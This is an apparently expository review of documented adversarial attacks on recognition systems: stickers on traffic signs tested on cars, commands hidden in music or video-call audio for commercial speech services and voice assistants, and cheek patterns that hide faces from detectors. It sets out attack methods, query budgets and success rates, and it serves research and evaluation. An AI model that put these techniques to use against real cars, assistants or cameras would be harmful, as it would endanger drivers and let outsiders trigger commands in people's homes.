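# Adversarial attacks on surveillance, autonomous driving and speech recognition systems: documented cases and their lessons

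## Adversarial attacks and closed recognition systems

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a machine learning system make a mistake. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four recent production cars. They put printed stickers on stop signs and speed limit signs and drove the cars past them. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack design and car they tested, two hid the stop sign from one of the cars on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked.

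The stickers are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a model give a wrong output. The model is the part of a recognition product, now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training. Much of the literature also requires that a person hardly notice the change. That makes sense for a digital photograph, but a sticker on a road sign can fool a model while in plain view. An attack is physical when the altered input reaches the system through its camera or microphone rather than as a file.

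*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that almost imperceptible changes to pictures could make an image network misclassify them, and that the same changes could also mislead a second network trained on different data. The second finding matters most for commercial products, because makers of surveillance cameras, cars and voice assistants seldom disclose their models, training data or processing steps. An outsider cannot calculate an attack directly on such a closed system, but can calculate one on a similar system, and it may work on the closed one too.

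### Why a small change can alter the output

The oldest explanation of adversarial examples still in wide use is arithmetical. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a model that multiplies each input value, such as a pixel's brightness, by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker changes each of *n* inputs by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With a million inputs, an average weight of 0.001 and an ε of 0.004, about one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image, the sum grows by 4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the sum by about 0.004 if the weights are all about equally large.

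Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks share the weakness because their components are largely linear. That explanation has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave in markedly non-linear ways even very close to the original input, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

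In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the training data. They altered each training picture slightly so that a standard model mistook it for another class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. The resulting pictures look mislabelled to people, but a new model trained on them classified unaltered pictures with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that people cannot see but that are associated with the assigned class in natural images. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why an attack on one often works on the other.

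A more recent proposal is that the way networks store features can make them vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one partly activates others. In small artificial networks, the attacks found by a standard search closely matched those the overlap predicted (a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means the same direction). The rate at which attacks transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features converged. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that it may be the primary cause, but grant that the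 field has no consensus. Evidence for large networks is still thin. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the evidence as ranging from models with known features to indirect measurements in trained networks.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Nobody finds these changes by hand. The attacker writes down a goal and lets a computer search for the change that best meets it. For a physical attack the search has to allow for the fact that a camera will meet the object at many angles and in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over such conditions, a method they named expectation over transformation. In words, the attacker chooses the change that minimises the expected loss towards his goal, averaged over viewing or listening conditions. In symbols:

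$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the original input, δ is the change, *f* is the model and *y*\* is the output the attacker wants. The loss *L* is a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches *y*\*. Each *t* is one set of conditions drawn from a range *T*: distance, rotation, lighting and camera noise for an image, or echo and background noise for a sound. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over those draws, and ε limits the size of the change. An attacker who wants any error, rather than a specific one, maximises the loss for the correct answer. Athalye and colleagues used a penalty on visible difference instead of the fixed limit ε.

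The best-known object in "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" is a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern optimised to make an image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and got it right twice. A baseball optimised to be labelled an espresso succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs. Attacks that had to work under a wider range of conditions generally required larger changes to the object's appearance, so an attack designed for a whole street scene tends to be more conspicuous than one designed for a fixed camera. The researchers could inspect the classifier's weights, and no tracking software or human operator checked its output.

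### Ways into a closed product

A white-box attack is made with knowledge of the model's internals, and a black-box attack is made without it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), uses the same division and adds a grey-box class for partial knowledge. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each input value to reduce the loss. An attacker targeting a closed product needs a substitute for that information.

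An attacker can instead design the attack on a surrogate model, which he can inspect, before trying it on the real target. Wang and colleagues chose this method, called a transfer attack, for their cars because they considered it the most realistic threat to commercial systems. The early paper *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against models hosted by Amazon and Google, after 800 queries to train the surrogate. But those models received digital inputs directly, not images captured through a lens or from a moving car.

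How well an attack transfers depends a good deal on how similar the two models are. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related architectures, but notes that an attacker who doesn't know the target model cannot count on finding a similar one. Transfer seemed even harder between speech systems. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review with its own experiments, found that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, even between two copies of one speech system trained separately on the same data with the same settings. However, *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presented a black-box attack that worked on commercial speech services and voice assistants.

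A query attack relies on the target's own outputs rather than on its likeness to another model. The attacker submits an input, observes the result, and repeatedly adjusts the input. If the target returns a confidence score, the attacker can see whether each adjustment helped. The search is slower if the target returns only a final decision. According to NIST, recent techniques can usually evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Query counts for speech attacks have varied widely. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists two earlier methods at about 300,000 queries and Devil's Whisper at about 1,500. Even 1,500 queries are practical only where an attacker can get results quickly and easily. A cloud service can return a result in seconds, but a car shows only one dashboard symbol each time it drives past a sign, and a police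 camera shows a passer-by no result.

Reverse engineering turns a closed product into a white-box one. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is the standard example. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the team already had root privilege (full administrative control) on the Autopilot computer when it generated its adversarial examples. Stickers on the road then led the car into the reverse lane. The result demonstrates a weakness in the lane recognition of one software version from 2018. It is much weaker evidence of what a stranger with stickers and no access to the computer could have achieved. Wang and colleagues knew of no general way to reverse-engineer commercial sign recognition.

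### From the sensor to the action

A model is only one part of a product, and what the other parts do with its errors decides whether an attack has consequences.

In a surveillance system, the camera sends video frames to a detector, a model that marks people, faces, vehicles or number plates and gives each a confidence score. The software discards detections that score below a threshold. In face recognition, a second model turns each detected face into a list of numbers designed to be similar for different pictures of the same person. The system compares this list with those of enrolled people and raises an alert when the similarity is high enough. An operator may then check the match. The system can recover from an error because a person walking past a camera appears in many frames, and one good frame may be enough for a match. The operator can also reject a false match. But a face that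 the detector misses is never compared with those of enrolled people, and at an automatic gate without an operator, a single false match may let the wrong person through.

The processing chain in a car is longer. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 53 papers on driving, divides it into perception, localisation, prediction and planning. Perception finds road users, lanes and signs in the sensor data, and localisation works out where the car is on the road. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path. Control software then follows that path using the steering, throttle and brakes. In driver assistance, a human remains responsible throughout, and the system may produce only a warning or a symbol on the dashboard.

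A perception error can become harmless or more serious further along this chain. Object tracking may keep track of a pedestrian through several frames in which the detector missed him, and a missed obstacle far ahead does no harm if the car detects it in time to brake. But a false obstacle may lead the planning module to order an emergency stop. In 2022, Shen and colleagues described separate modules as the industry norm. If a manufacturer instead uses a single network from camera to steering, outsiders have even fewer places to look for the point of failure.

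Abdullah and colleagues describe how a voice assistant usually processes audio from its microphone. Signal processing picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters out high frequencies and cuts the remaining audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. It then reduces each frame to the features that matter most to human hearing. A model assigns probabilities to the possible characters in each frame, and a decoder searches for the most likely words. Finally, the assistant matches the transcription to a command and carries it out.

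Early filtering can remove part of an attack, but it can also help one, because feature extraction discards information and two sounds that differ to a listener may produce similar features. The decoder can correct errors in both legitimate and hostile commands. For the spoken word "lock", a model might produce "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk", and the decoder turns either into the right word. It may similarly complete a slightly garbled hostile command. The potential harm then depends largely on the product. A request for the weather does little damage, but unlocking a door could cause harm unless the assistant first asks for confirmation or checks the speaker's voice.

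### What counts as success

Most attacks on cameras and cars aim to cause one of two errors. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, such as the stop signs in the car tests. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. In face recognition, dodging means not being recognised, and impersonation means being recognised as a specific other person. Sharif and colleagues used printed eyeglass frames for both, in what NIST lists among the first physical attacks. In the comparison described above, dodging lowers a face's similarity to the person's own entry, while impersonation raises its similarity to someone else's. A command hidden in music resembles an appearing attack because the assistant transcribes words that no listener heard.

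The attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect, can be measured for the recognition model alone or for the whole product. An attack succeeds at the model level if the model gives a wrong output, such as missing a sign in a video frame, and at the system level if the product takes a wrong action or displays wrong information. Researchers long preferred model-level success, which is far easier to measure. Only 25.4% of the works that Shen and colleagues reviewed evaluated the whole system, and *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that all earlier evaluations of attacks meant to hide objects from self-driving cars had relied on frame-by-frame detection rates.

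Testers cannot infer an attack's success on the dashboard from its success rate over single frames, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars used spatial memorisation, in which a car that has detected a sign keeps it in memory until it has passed the sign's position. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might otherwise store the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. As a result, a hiding attack with a high success rate over single frames can still fail completely on the dashboard, and an appearing attack with a low rate can succeed. In a closed car, the tester normally sees only the dashboard and the car's behaviour, and so cannot tell which stage of the system made an attack fail.

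Evidence about closed products comes from several kinds of work, each with its own blind spots.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on one product | The whole product can fail under the tested conditions | How common the weakness is, or whether it survives a software update |
| Measurement across products | How far an attack carries over between makes and models | Which hidden component made an attack fail |
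| Simulation or small vehicle | How a recognition error affects braking and steering over many runs, including crashes | Whether a production car would react in the same way |
| Public demonstration | An effect occurred at least once on a real product | A success rate, since failed attempts may go unreported |
| Incident record | What people have done to systems in use | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
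| Practitioner survey | What builders and operators fear and prepare for | Whether their products would resist an attack |
| Laboratory test of a defence | How much the defence lowers the attack success rate on a known model | Whether products use it, or whether it withstands adaptive attacks that the test left out |

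## Experiments on commercial speech services and voice assistants

Researchers have attacked both cloud speech services and voice assistants. A cloud speech service receives an audio file and returns a transcript. A voice assistant, such as Siri on an iPhone or Alexa on an Amazon Echo, listens through a microphone and carries out the command it recognises. An attacker can send a clip to a service unaltered, but a clip played to an assistant must still work after the loudspeaker, room and microphone have distorted it. In most of the experiments below, the attacker wants the system to recognise an exact phrase, such as "open the door", in a clip that people hear only as music or noise.

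### Why sound is harder to attack than pictures

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* attributes part of the difficulty of attacking speech systems to the size of the input. At a typical rate of 16,000 values per second, a short clip contains nearly 100,000 values, compared with hundreds or thousands in the small test images common in image-attack research. The comparison is a little unfair, since an ordinary photograph has millions. Context is probably the bigger obstacle. A recogniser interprets each moment of sound together with its neighbours, and its decoder favours likely sequences of words. A change that produces the desired syllable may spoil the next one, so the attacker has to adjust the whole phrase together.

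An outsider also gets little guidance. If the target returns only a transcript, a clip that just misses the chosen phrase may produce the same text as one that is far from it. Makers also don't disclose the filtering and feature extraction that come before the model. In *KenKu*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested an early white-box attack that depends on such details and had succeeded every time on DeepSpeech, an open speech model from Mozilla. They submitted its clips for ten commands to five commercial services, and all 50 attempts failed.

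Playing the clip aloud further weakens the attack. A small loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies badly, the walls return echoes, and the microphone adds distortion. Recognisers handle ordinary speech well under these conditions because they were trained on recordings made in many rooms, but a finely calculated disturbance often stops working. Including simulated echoes and noise in the search for the disturbance helps, but the attacker runs that search on a model they can inspect, not on the commercial product.

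### Devil's Whisper

Chen and colleagues wanted to hide commands in songs and have commercial assistants carry them out. They tried simpler attacks before their final one, Devil's Whisper. Comparing the attacks shows what the final one needed.

The researchers began with a plain transfer attack, designed on a large open speech model. Its clips worked for all ten commands on Google's model for telephone calls, for none on Google's model for short voice commands, and for 26% of the commands on the devices. Next they trained a surrogate model only on answers from the Google service for short commands, using about 5,100 queries that gave them roughly 24 hours of labelled audio. They used this surrogate to design clips for four commands. One of the four worked on the service, which is the 25% transfer rate the paper reports, and none worked on a Google Home loudspeaker. In the image experiments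 of 2016, 800 queries had been enough for success rates of around 90%.

Chen and colleagues consider it practically impossible to copy a commercial recogniser in full, because its maker trained a complex model on a very large private collection of speech. Their surrogate had learned the target's answers for only a handful of synthetic phrases, which may explain why it achieved much less despite using much more data. It could agree with Google on those phrases and still draw the boundaries between similar sounds quite differently, and an adversarial clip depends on where those boundaries lie.

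The working version alternates between two models. A large open model shapes the clip until it has most of the command's acoustic features, then a small surrogate, trained for one target, adjusts the clip to suit that target. If the clip still fails, it goes back to the large model. To train the surrogate, the team had synthetic voices speak ten commands, distorted the recordings and kept those that the target still recognised. They reasoned that each product tolerates different distortions, so these recordings would reflect how that target behaves. They also added general speech recordings to keep the surrogate from overfitting to the ten commands. About 1,500 queries were enough for one target.

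In one example using both models, Chen and colleagues hid the command "clear notification" in audio sent to Amazon's transcription service. The service first returned "I don't", then "notification" after some rounds of adjustment using the surrogate, and finally the whole command. When they left out the target-specific training and alternated between two general models instead, only one of four commands worked on the Google service, and again none worked on Google Home.

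In tests in October 2019, the full attack produced working clips for all ten commands on both Google models and on the Microsoft and IBM services, but for only four on Amazon Transcribe. The Amazon result is weak evidence of resistance, because the service also failed to transcribe some of the commands in plain synthetic speech. Among the assistants, all ten commands worked on Google Assistant, Microsoft's Cortana and an Amazon Echo, and nine worked on Google Home. IBM had no assistant, so the team played the IBM clips aloud, recorded them on a phone and submitted the recordings, all ten of which worked.

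The resulting average of 98% is a share of commands, and a command counted as a success if at least one clip made the device obey twice in up to 30 plays. The success rate per play was much lower. For 12 of the 50 commands, the clip worked in a third of the plays or fewer. On Google Assistant, the clip for "call 911" worked in 19 of 30 plays, but the one for setting an alarm worked in only 4. This may not matter to an attacker who can repeat a song many times, but an attacker who gets a single chance is much less likely to succeed.

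The distances were also mostly short. In a comparison with other methods, the loudspeaker stood 5 to 15 centimetres from the device. The longest distances Chen and colleagues mention are 2 metres for one command to the Echo and 50 centimetres for one to Cortana.

The team surveyed listeners online about what they heard and kept 70 valid questionnaires. On average, 17.5% of the answers described the clips as normal music, 66.4% mentioned noise and 16.1% mentioned someone talking. Nobody made out more than half of the words of a command on first hearing, and 1.4% did on the second. For comparison, the team mixed a spoken command into each song and set the song's volume so that the command worked about as often as in Devil's Whisper. On average, 42.9% of listeners made out most of the command in those clips on first hearing. When the team instead set the volume so that the song was disturbed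 about as lightly as in Devil's Whisper, seven of eight mixtures did not work at all. The optimisation therefore made commands work with less disturbance to the song than mixing usually allowed, although most listeners still noticed that something was wrong with the music.

### Attacks with only a transcript, or with no answers at all

Devil's Whisper used the confidence scores that some services return with a transcript. Providers can stop returning these scores, and several Chinese providers already returned none. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* presents two attacks that do not need them, Occam for cloud services and NI-Occam for voice assistants.

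Occam is a query attack that starts with a synthetic recording of the command, which the service already transcribes correctly, and changes it step by step to resemble a harmless recording. After each step it gets a transcript from the service and keeps the change only if the transcript is still the command. Because a clip has too many values to adjust at once, the method divides them into groups, adjusts one group at a time and regroups them as it goes. In the experiments it used 30,000 queries per clip, or 10,000 on Google.

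The attack succeeded for all ten commands on the services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. But a method that starts from a working clip and never accepts a failing one can hardly score less than 100%. Five older methods of the same type, which the study ran for comparison, also scored 100% on every service. What separates them is how much of the original command remains audible at the end, and for that the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio:

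$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

*P*<sub>signal</sub> is the average power of the harmless recording, and *P*<sub>noise</sub> is the average power of everything the attacker added. The result is in decibels, where 0 means the two are equally strong and every 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in power. Occam's average over all services was 14.23 decibels, so the recording was about 26 times as powerful as the disturbance. The older methods averaged between 6 and 9 decibels on speech recognition. NI-Occam's result was 9.65 decibels, which makes the recording about nine times as powerful. The disturbance's amplitude was about a fifth of the recording's for Occam and a third for NI-Occam, far more than the single brightness step that can mislead an image classifier.

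The signal-to-noise ratio is only a rough guide to what people notice. Because it averages over the whole clip, the ratio can be good even if the clip contains a short, loud burst of noise. Noise that blends into the music may also go unnoticed despite a poor ratio. Most of these studies therefore also asked listeners.

NI-Occam (non-interactive Occam) is a transfer attack built on one open speech model, and it sends the target no queries. It reconstructs inside the music the parts of a natural spoken command that matter most for recognition, in the hope that any recogniser will respond to them. In a quiet laboratory, with the loudspeaker about 15 centimetres away, 52% of the commands worked within three plays. Six out of ten worked on each of Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant, and four out of ten on each of Google Assistant and an Amazon Echo. In a noisy café at 50 centimetres, the rate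 on Siri and the Echo fell to 20%.

Laying a spoken command over the music worked for 20% of the commands, but more than 80% of listeners recognised those commands at once, compared with 6.4% for NI-Occam. NI-Occam's average success rate of 52% is a strong result against a product that the attacker has never queried, but it was measured with the loudspeaker almost touching the phone.

### Through a video call

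An attacker can play adversarial audio through the loudspeaker of the victim's own computer. In *When Evil Calls* (2022), Liu, Yu and colleagues used an attack called TAINT to send adversarial clips through video meetings, either to corrupt an automatic transcript or to play from a participant's loudspeaker near a voice assistant.

Meeting software damages such clips by compressing the sound, suppressing what it classifies as noise, removing low and high frequencies and losing packets. When the team passed clips from eight earlier methods through Zoom, six methods failed on all ten commands and another, which disguises speech as noise, succeeded on one. Only Occam still worked for all ten, and its signal-to-noise ratio fell from 15.33 to 9.42 decibels. TAINT therefore includes the channel in the search. It uses the target's transcripts to estimate in which direction to change the clip, smooths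 out the channel's random effects over successive estimates and confines the disturbance to frequencies that the software lets through.

The attack worked for all ten commands on each of four transcription services, through each of five programs (Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet), with at most 1,500 queries per clip. Against Google Assistant, Cortana and the Echo, 77% of the clips worked on the first play and 95% within three plays when the device was within half a metre of the victim's loudspeaker. Google Assistant through Teams had the lowest success rate, at five out of ten after three plays.

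Liu and colleagues also tested the attack under harder conditions. Across two rooms and two loudspeakers, first-play success against Google Assistant fell from 80% at half a metre to 58% at one metre and 45% at one and a half. On a very poor connection, three of ten clips worked on Cortana on the first play. Competing speech reduced success the most. When another participant was giving a talk or a television was on in the room, only one clip in ten worked on the first play, although all of them worked within ten plays. The software did not mark the attacker as the active speaker in these tests. In the listener study, nobody recognised a command on the first or second hearing. The clips sounded like sirens, aircraft or crying babies, which are less surprising in a video meeting than a distorted pop song. The attack cannot reach a participant who wears headphones.

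### Fewer queries

Later studies tried to make the attack cheaper. Wu and colleagues removed the target from the search altogether. The features that most recognisers extract are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCC, which describe how a sound's energy is spread over frequency bands. KenKu looks for a clip whose coefficients match those of the spoken command while its waveform stays close to a song:

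$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert \mathrm{MFCC}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{MFCC}(y)\rVert_2+\lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

Here *x* is the song, δ the disturbance, *y* the spoken command and λ a number that sets the balance between success and stealth. Unlike the general form of the attack in the previous section, this formula contains no model, so one clip takes about 30 seconds to compute, compared with half an hour or more for earlier song-based methods. The attacker still needs some queries to find a good value of λ for each service, but can then reuse that value for other commands.

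The song version worked for all ten commands on all five services tested, at 12.04 decibels. On Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, 60% of the commands worked within three plays from 10 centimetres, 50% from 30 centimetres and 16.7% from one metre. Wu and colleagues also tested a version without music, which turns the command into harsh noise. It worked every time from 10 centimetres, but 46% of listeners understood the command the first time they heard it.

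KenKu's listener study included unaltered songs as a control. For these, 15.4% of listeners reported noise and 1.4% reported talking. For KenKu's altered songs, the figures were 39.6% and 16.4%, and 1.6% of listeners recognised the command at once. About three quarters of listeners reported noise for Devil's Whisper and NI-Occam.

*PhantomSound* (2023), a query attack, reports needing about 1,500 queries, or 25 minutes, to produce a chosen phrase and about 300 to produce any wrong transcript. It worked over the air on five commercial devices. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, needed far fewer queries. They alter a speech synthesiser's internal representation of the text rather than the finished audio, so the synthesiser speaks a garbled version of the command. Since synthesis and recognition both link text to sound, the result may remain close to the command for a recogniser even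 when people can no longer understand it.

With about 35 queries per clip, the best version of ALIF had a 95.8% success rate with twelve phrases across the speech services of Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. A version that queries the service only once per clip succeeded about a third of the time. Cheng and colleagues' claim that ALIF is 97.7% more efficient than Devil's Whisper compares two different counts. ALIF's 35 queries are for a single clip, but they generated ten clips for each phrase and kept the best, so each phrase took something like 350 queries. Devil's Whisper used 1,500 queries to train a surrogate for ten commands, plus more to test each clip in progress. ALIF may still need fewer queries per phrase, but surely not forty times fewer.

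For physical attacks, ALIF needed about 400 queries per clip. The clips worked within ten plays from 15 centimetres for 80% of the commands on an Echo and 58.3% on Cortana. In a bedroom test with seven clips and one loudspeaker, the Echo recognised six clips at 15 centimetres, three at 50 centimetres and one at two metres, while Cortana recognised four at two metres. In a more reverberant meeting room, no clip played through the same loudspeaker worked on either assistant at two metres.

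ALIF trades stealth for economy, and nobody would mistake its audio for music. The 20 volunteers rated its intelligibility at 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the five native English speakers among them rated it at 1.7, and their transcripts had a word error rate of 55%. A native speaker in the room might well understand enough to become suspicious.

The table compares the attacks, but its last column in particular cannot be used to rank them, because the entries involve different distances and numbers of attempts.

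| Attack | Queries to the target | Signal-to-noise ratio | Success on cloud services | Success on assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper (2020) | About 1,500 for ten commands, plus tests of each clip | 9 to 12 dB on assistants | 88% of commands | 98% of commands, at least 2 of up to 30 plays |
| Occam (2021) | 30,000 per clip, 10,000 on Google | 14.4 dB on speech recognition | 100% | Designed for services only |
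| NI-Occam (2021) | None | 9.7 dB | 24% in a 2023 retest | 52% within 3 plays at 15 cm |
| TAINT (2022) | At most 1,500 per clip | 10 to 15 dB on assistants | 100% through five meeting programs | 95% within 3 plays, up to 50 cm from the victim's loudspeaker |
| KenKu (2023) | None during the search | 12.0 dB | 100% | 60% at 10 cm and 17% at 1 m, within 3 plays |
| ALIF (2024) | About 35 per clip for services, 400 for assistants | Not comparable, as the clip is garbled speech | 96% | 69% within 10 plays at 15 cm |

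### Attacks on the microphone

All of these attacks cause a recognition model to make mistakes. Another family of attacks exploits the microphone, and the two are often confused because in both, an assistant carries out a command that nobody noticed. In the ultrasound attack DolphinAttack, which Chen and colleagues describe among earlier work, the sender shifts a spoken command to frequencies above human hearing. Imperfections in the microphone's circuit shift it back into the audible range, so the assistant receives normal speech. Laser light whose brightness follows a recorded voice can produce a similar signal in a microphone, and electromagnetic interference can do so through a headset cable. In these attacks the recogniser correctly transcribes the command it receives, so training it on adversarial examples would not help. A better microphone or an input filter would do little against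 a command hidden in audible music.

### Retests and newer assistants

If a clip from these experiments stops working after the maker updates the product, the same method may still produce new clips that work.

Adversarial clips have varied in how long they keep working. In January 2019, seven clips from Chen and colleagues worked on Siri, for which Apple offered no public transcription service to query, but from July 2019 they no longer did. The team then tried eight songs with a plainly audible spoken command mixed in, and only one worked. They suspect that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech over music, in which case the change was not aimed specifically at adversarial examples. Most of ALIF's clips kept working during a shorter test. Of those that worked on 1 October 2022, all still worked on Amazon's service in mid-January 2023, as did 94% on Tencent's, 92% on Microsoft's and 74%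 on iFlytek's. This test lasted only three and a half months and covered the digital clips, not the ones for voice assistants.

Success rates have varied when published attacks were rerun. On Google's service, Devil's Whisper worked for all ten commands in 2019, for five in the 2021 rerun by the team behind Occam, and for nine in Wu and colleagues' 2023 paper. Over the same five services, the two reruns averaged 54% and 70%. If the providers had steadily hardened their products, the later average should have been lower. Differences in how each team rebuilt the attack probably matter at least as much as changes to the services. Both reruns lacked confidence scores on some or all of the services, and both appeared in papers presenting a competing attack, which gave the teams less reason to tune the old one carefully. On voice assistants, NI-Occam's success rate fell from an earlier 52% at 15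 centimetres to 26.7% at 30 centimetres in the 2023 tests. Updates, the greater distance, and the different phones and loudspeakers may each explain part of the drop.

The products have since changed more than they did in any update covered by these tests. Microsoft has withdrawn Cortana as a stand-alone assistant, and Amazon and Google have been rebuilding theirs around large language models. Some newer systems use an audio-language model, which can generate a reply from sound without first producing a transcript. An attacker can then target the reply or the action, so the exact wording matters less and a half-garbled request might still have an effect. However, a model that takes account of context might question a command buried in a song. The success rates above measure whether a system recognised a fixed phrase, so they cannot confirm or rule out either possibility.

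### What helps and what hinders an attacker

Open access to cloud services made most of these attacks possible. Anyone with an account can test clips cheaply. Liu and colleagues put the cost of 300,000 queries to Google at up to $1,200. At that rate, the 1,500 queries that TAINT needs would cost about $6. Providers can limit the rate of queries or look for long series of similar clips, but attacks that need few or no queries would evade most such measures. The services are useful to attackers because a company's voice assistant often resembles the speech service it sells. Amazon was an exception in 2019, when its transcription service and its Echo responded quite differently to the same clips.

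Shared design helps too. KenKu works across five companies' services because a description of sound that suits one recogniser tends to suit the others.

Many assistants also accept commands from any voice. Checking who is speaking would stop some attacks, but Occam, a digital attack, deceived commercial speaker recognition services using a single recording of the victim. Its designers left a robust physical version under the same conditions as an open problem. According to *PhantomSound*, its clips also passed three checks for a live human voice more than 95% of the time.

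Distance and background noise are the most consistent obstacles, and every study that measured them found that success fell steeply within a metre or two. The wake word is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues hid it in the clip with the command. Wu and colleagues pressed a button to wake the assistant before each clip, as in the NI-Occam tests, because wake-word detectors often check the user's voice. Their success rates therefore leave out a step that a real attacker would have to manage.

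The last obstacle is that most listeners notice the music is noisy, even if they cannot say why. This does not matter in an empty room, but there the attacker does not need an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues also played plain synthetic commands to the four assistants, and these worked in all 80 attempts. Ordinary broadcasts have similarly set off assistants in people's homes. Hiding the command is useful only when someone is close enough to hear it, would object to a spoken order and will tolerate a strange-sounding song.

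## Experiments on face recognition products and surveillance cameras

A face recognition product usually runs several models, and an attack that defeats one may not affect the others. A report that someone "fooled face recognition" can refer to any of four tasks.

| Task | What the model decides | What an attack on it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | Whether and where a person appears in the frame | The system does not count or track the person |
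| Face detection | Whether and where a face appears | No face goes on to matching |
| Face matching | Whose face it is | Dodging or impersonation |
| Liveness checking | Whether a real face is in front of the camera, or a photograph, screen or mask | The system accepts an impersonator's disguise as a real face |

To match two pictures, the product calculates how closely the lists of numbers that its model *f* produces from them point in the same direction:

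$$s(a,b)=\frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\lVert f(a)\rVert\,\lVert f(b)\rVert}$$

If this similarity *s* exceeds a threshold δ, the product treats pictures *a* and *b* as showing the same person. Impersonation is usually harder than dodging, because an impersonator has to resemble one particular person, while a dodger can resemble anyone else. A phone lock compares a face only with the owner's, so a thief has to impersonate the owner. A camera with a watchlist compares each passer-by with many people, and someone on the list would want to dodge.

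Physical tests on closed products are rare. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists seven earlier physical attacks on face recognition. Two of those teams had tested a commercial recogniser, one had tested a commercial liveness check, and none had run more than 30 physical tests.

### Clothing and person detection

Adversarial clothing, such as a T-shirt with a computed pattern, is mostly used against person detection. Designers tend to work with open detectors because they can use them directly to calculate the pattern. *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a printed pattern that hid people from YOLOv2, an openly published detector, and classes it with attacks that work only on the system they were designed for. Such a result is poor evidence that the pattern would work against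 a closed surveillance camera.

Even a shirt that worked on a commercial camera might not conceal who was wearing it, because the shirt leaves the face uncovered and a product can search the frame for faces without first detecting people.

### Cheek patches and face detection

Ma and colleagues tried to make the face detectors in closed products miss faces altogether. Their participants wore printed patterns on both cheeks. The team designed the patterns using three public face detectors, without access to the products' software.

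For each of the three public detectors, the researchers computed a heat map showing which parts of the picture contributed most to the detector's score for "face". On a bare face, the heat concentrates on the facial features. The researchers averaged the three maps and used a computer to adjust the pattern until the heat was spread as evenly as possible over the whole picture.

An attack designed against the average of three face detectors should transfer better than an attack on a single detector. A model's weak spots are partly accidents of its training, and these differ between models. But every face detector has to respond to eyes, noses, mouths and the edges around them, so a pattern that disrupts this response has a fair chance of working on a detector the attacker has never seen. Averaging also favours weaknesses that the models share, because a change that affects only one of the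 three has little influence on the average. In tests at 60 centimetres, adding a second public detector to the design improved the success rate by 40%, and adding a third improved it by another 12%.

Seventeen people took part in the trials, which tested the camera apps of four phones (an iPhone XR and models from Samsung, Xiaomi and Vivo, all several years old by 2025), the Windows 10 camera app on a laptop, the photo app B612, the payment app Alipay, and a surveillance camera. The surveillance camera had a face detector and an infrared temperature sensor, and many buildings installed cameras of this kind during the Covid-19 pandemic.

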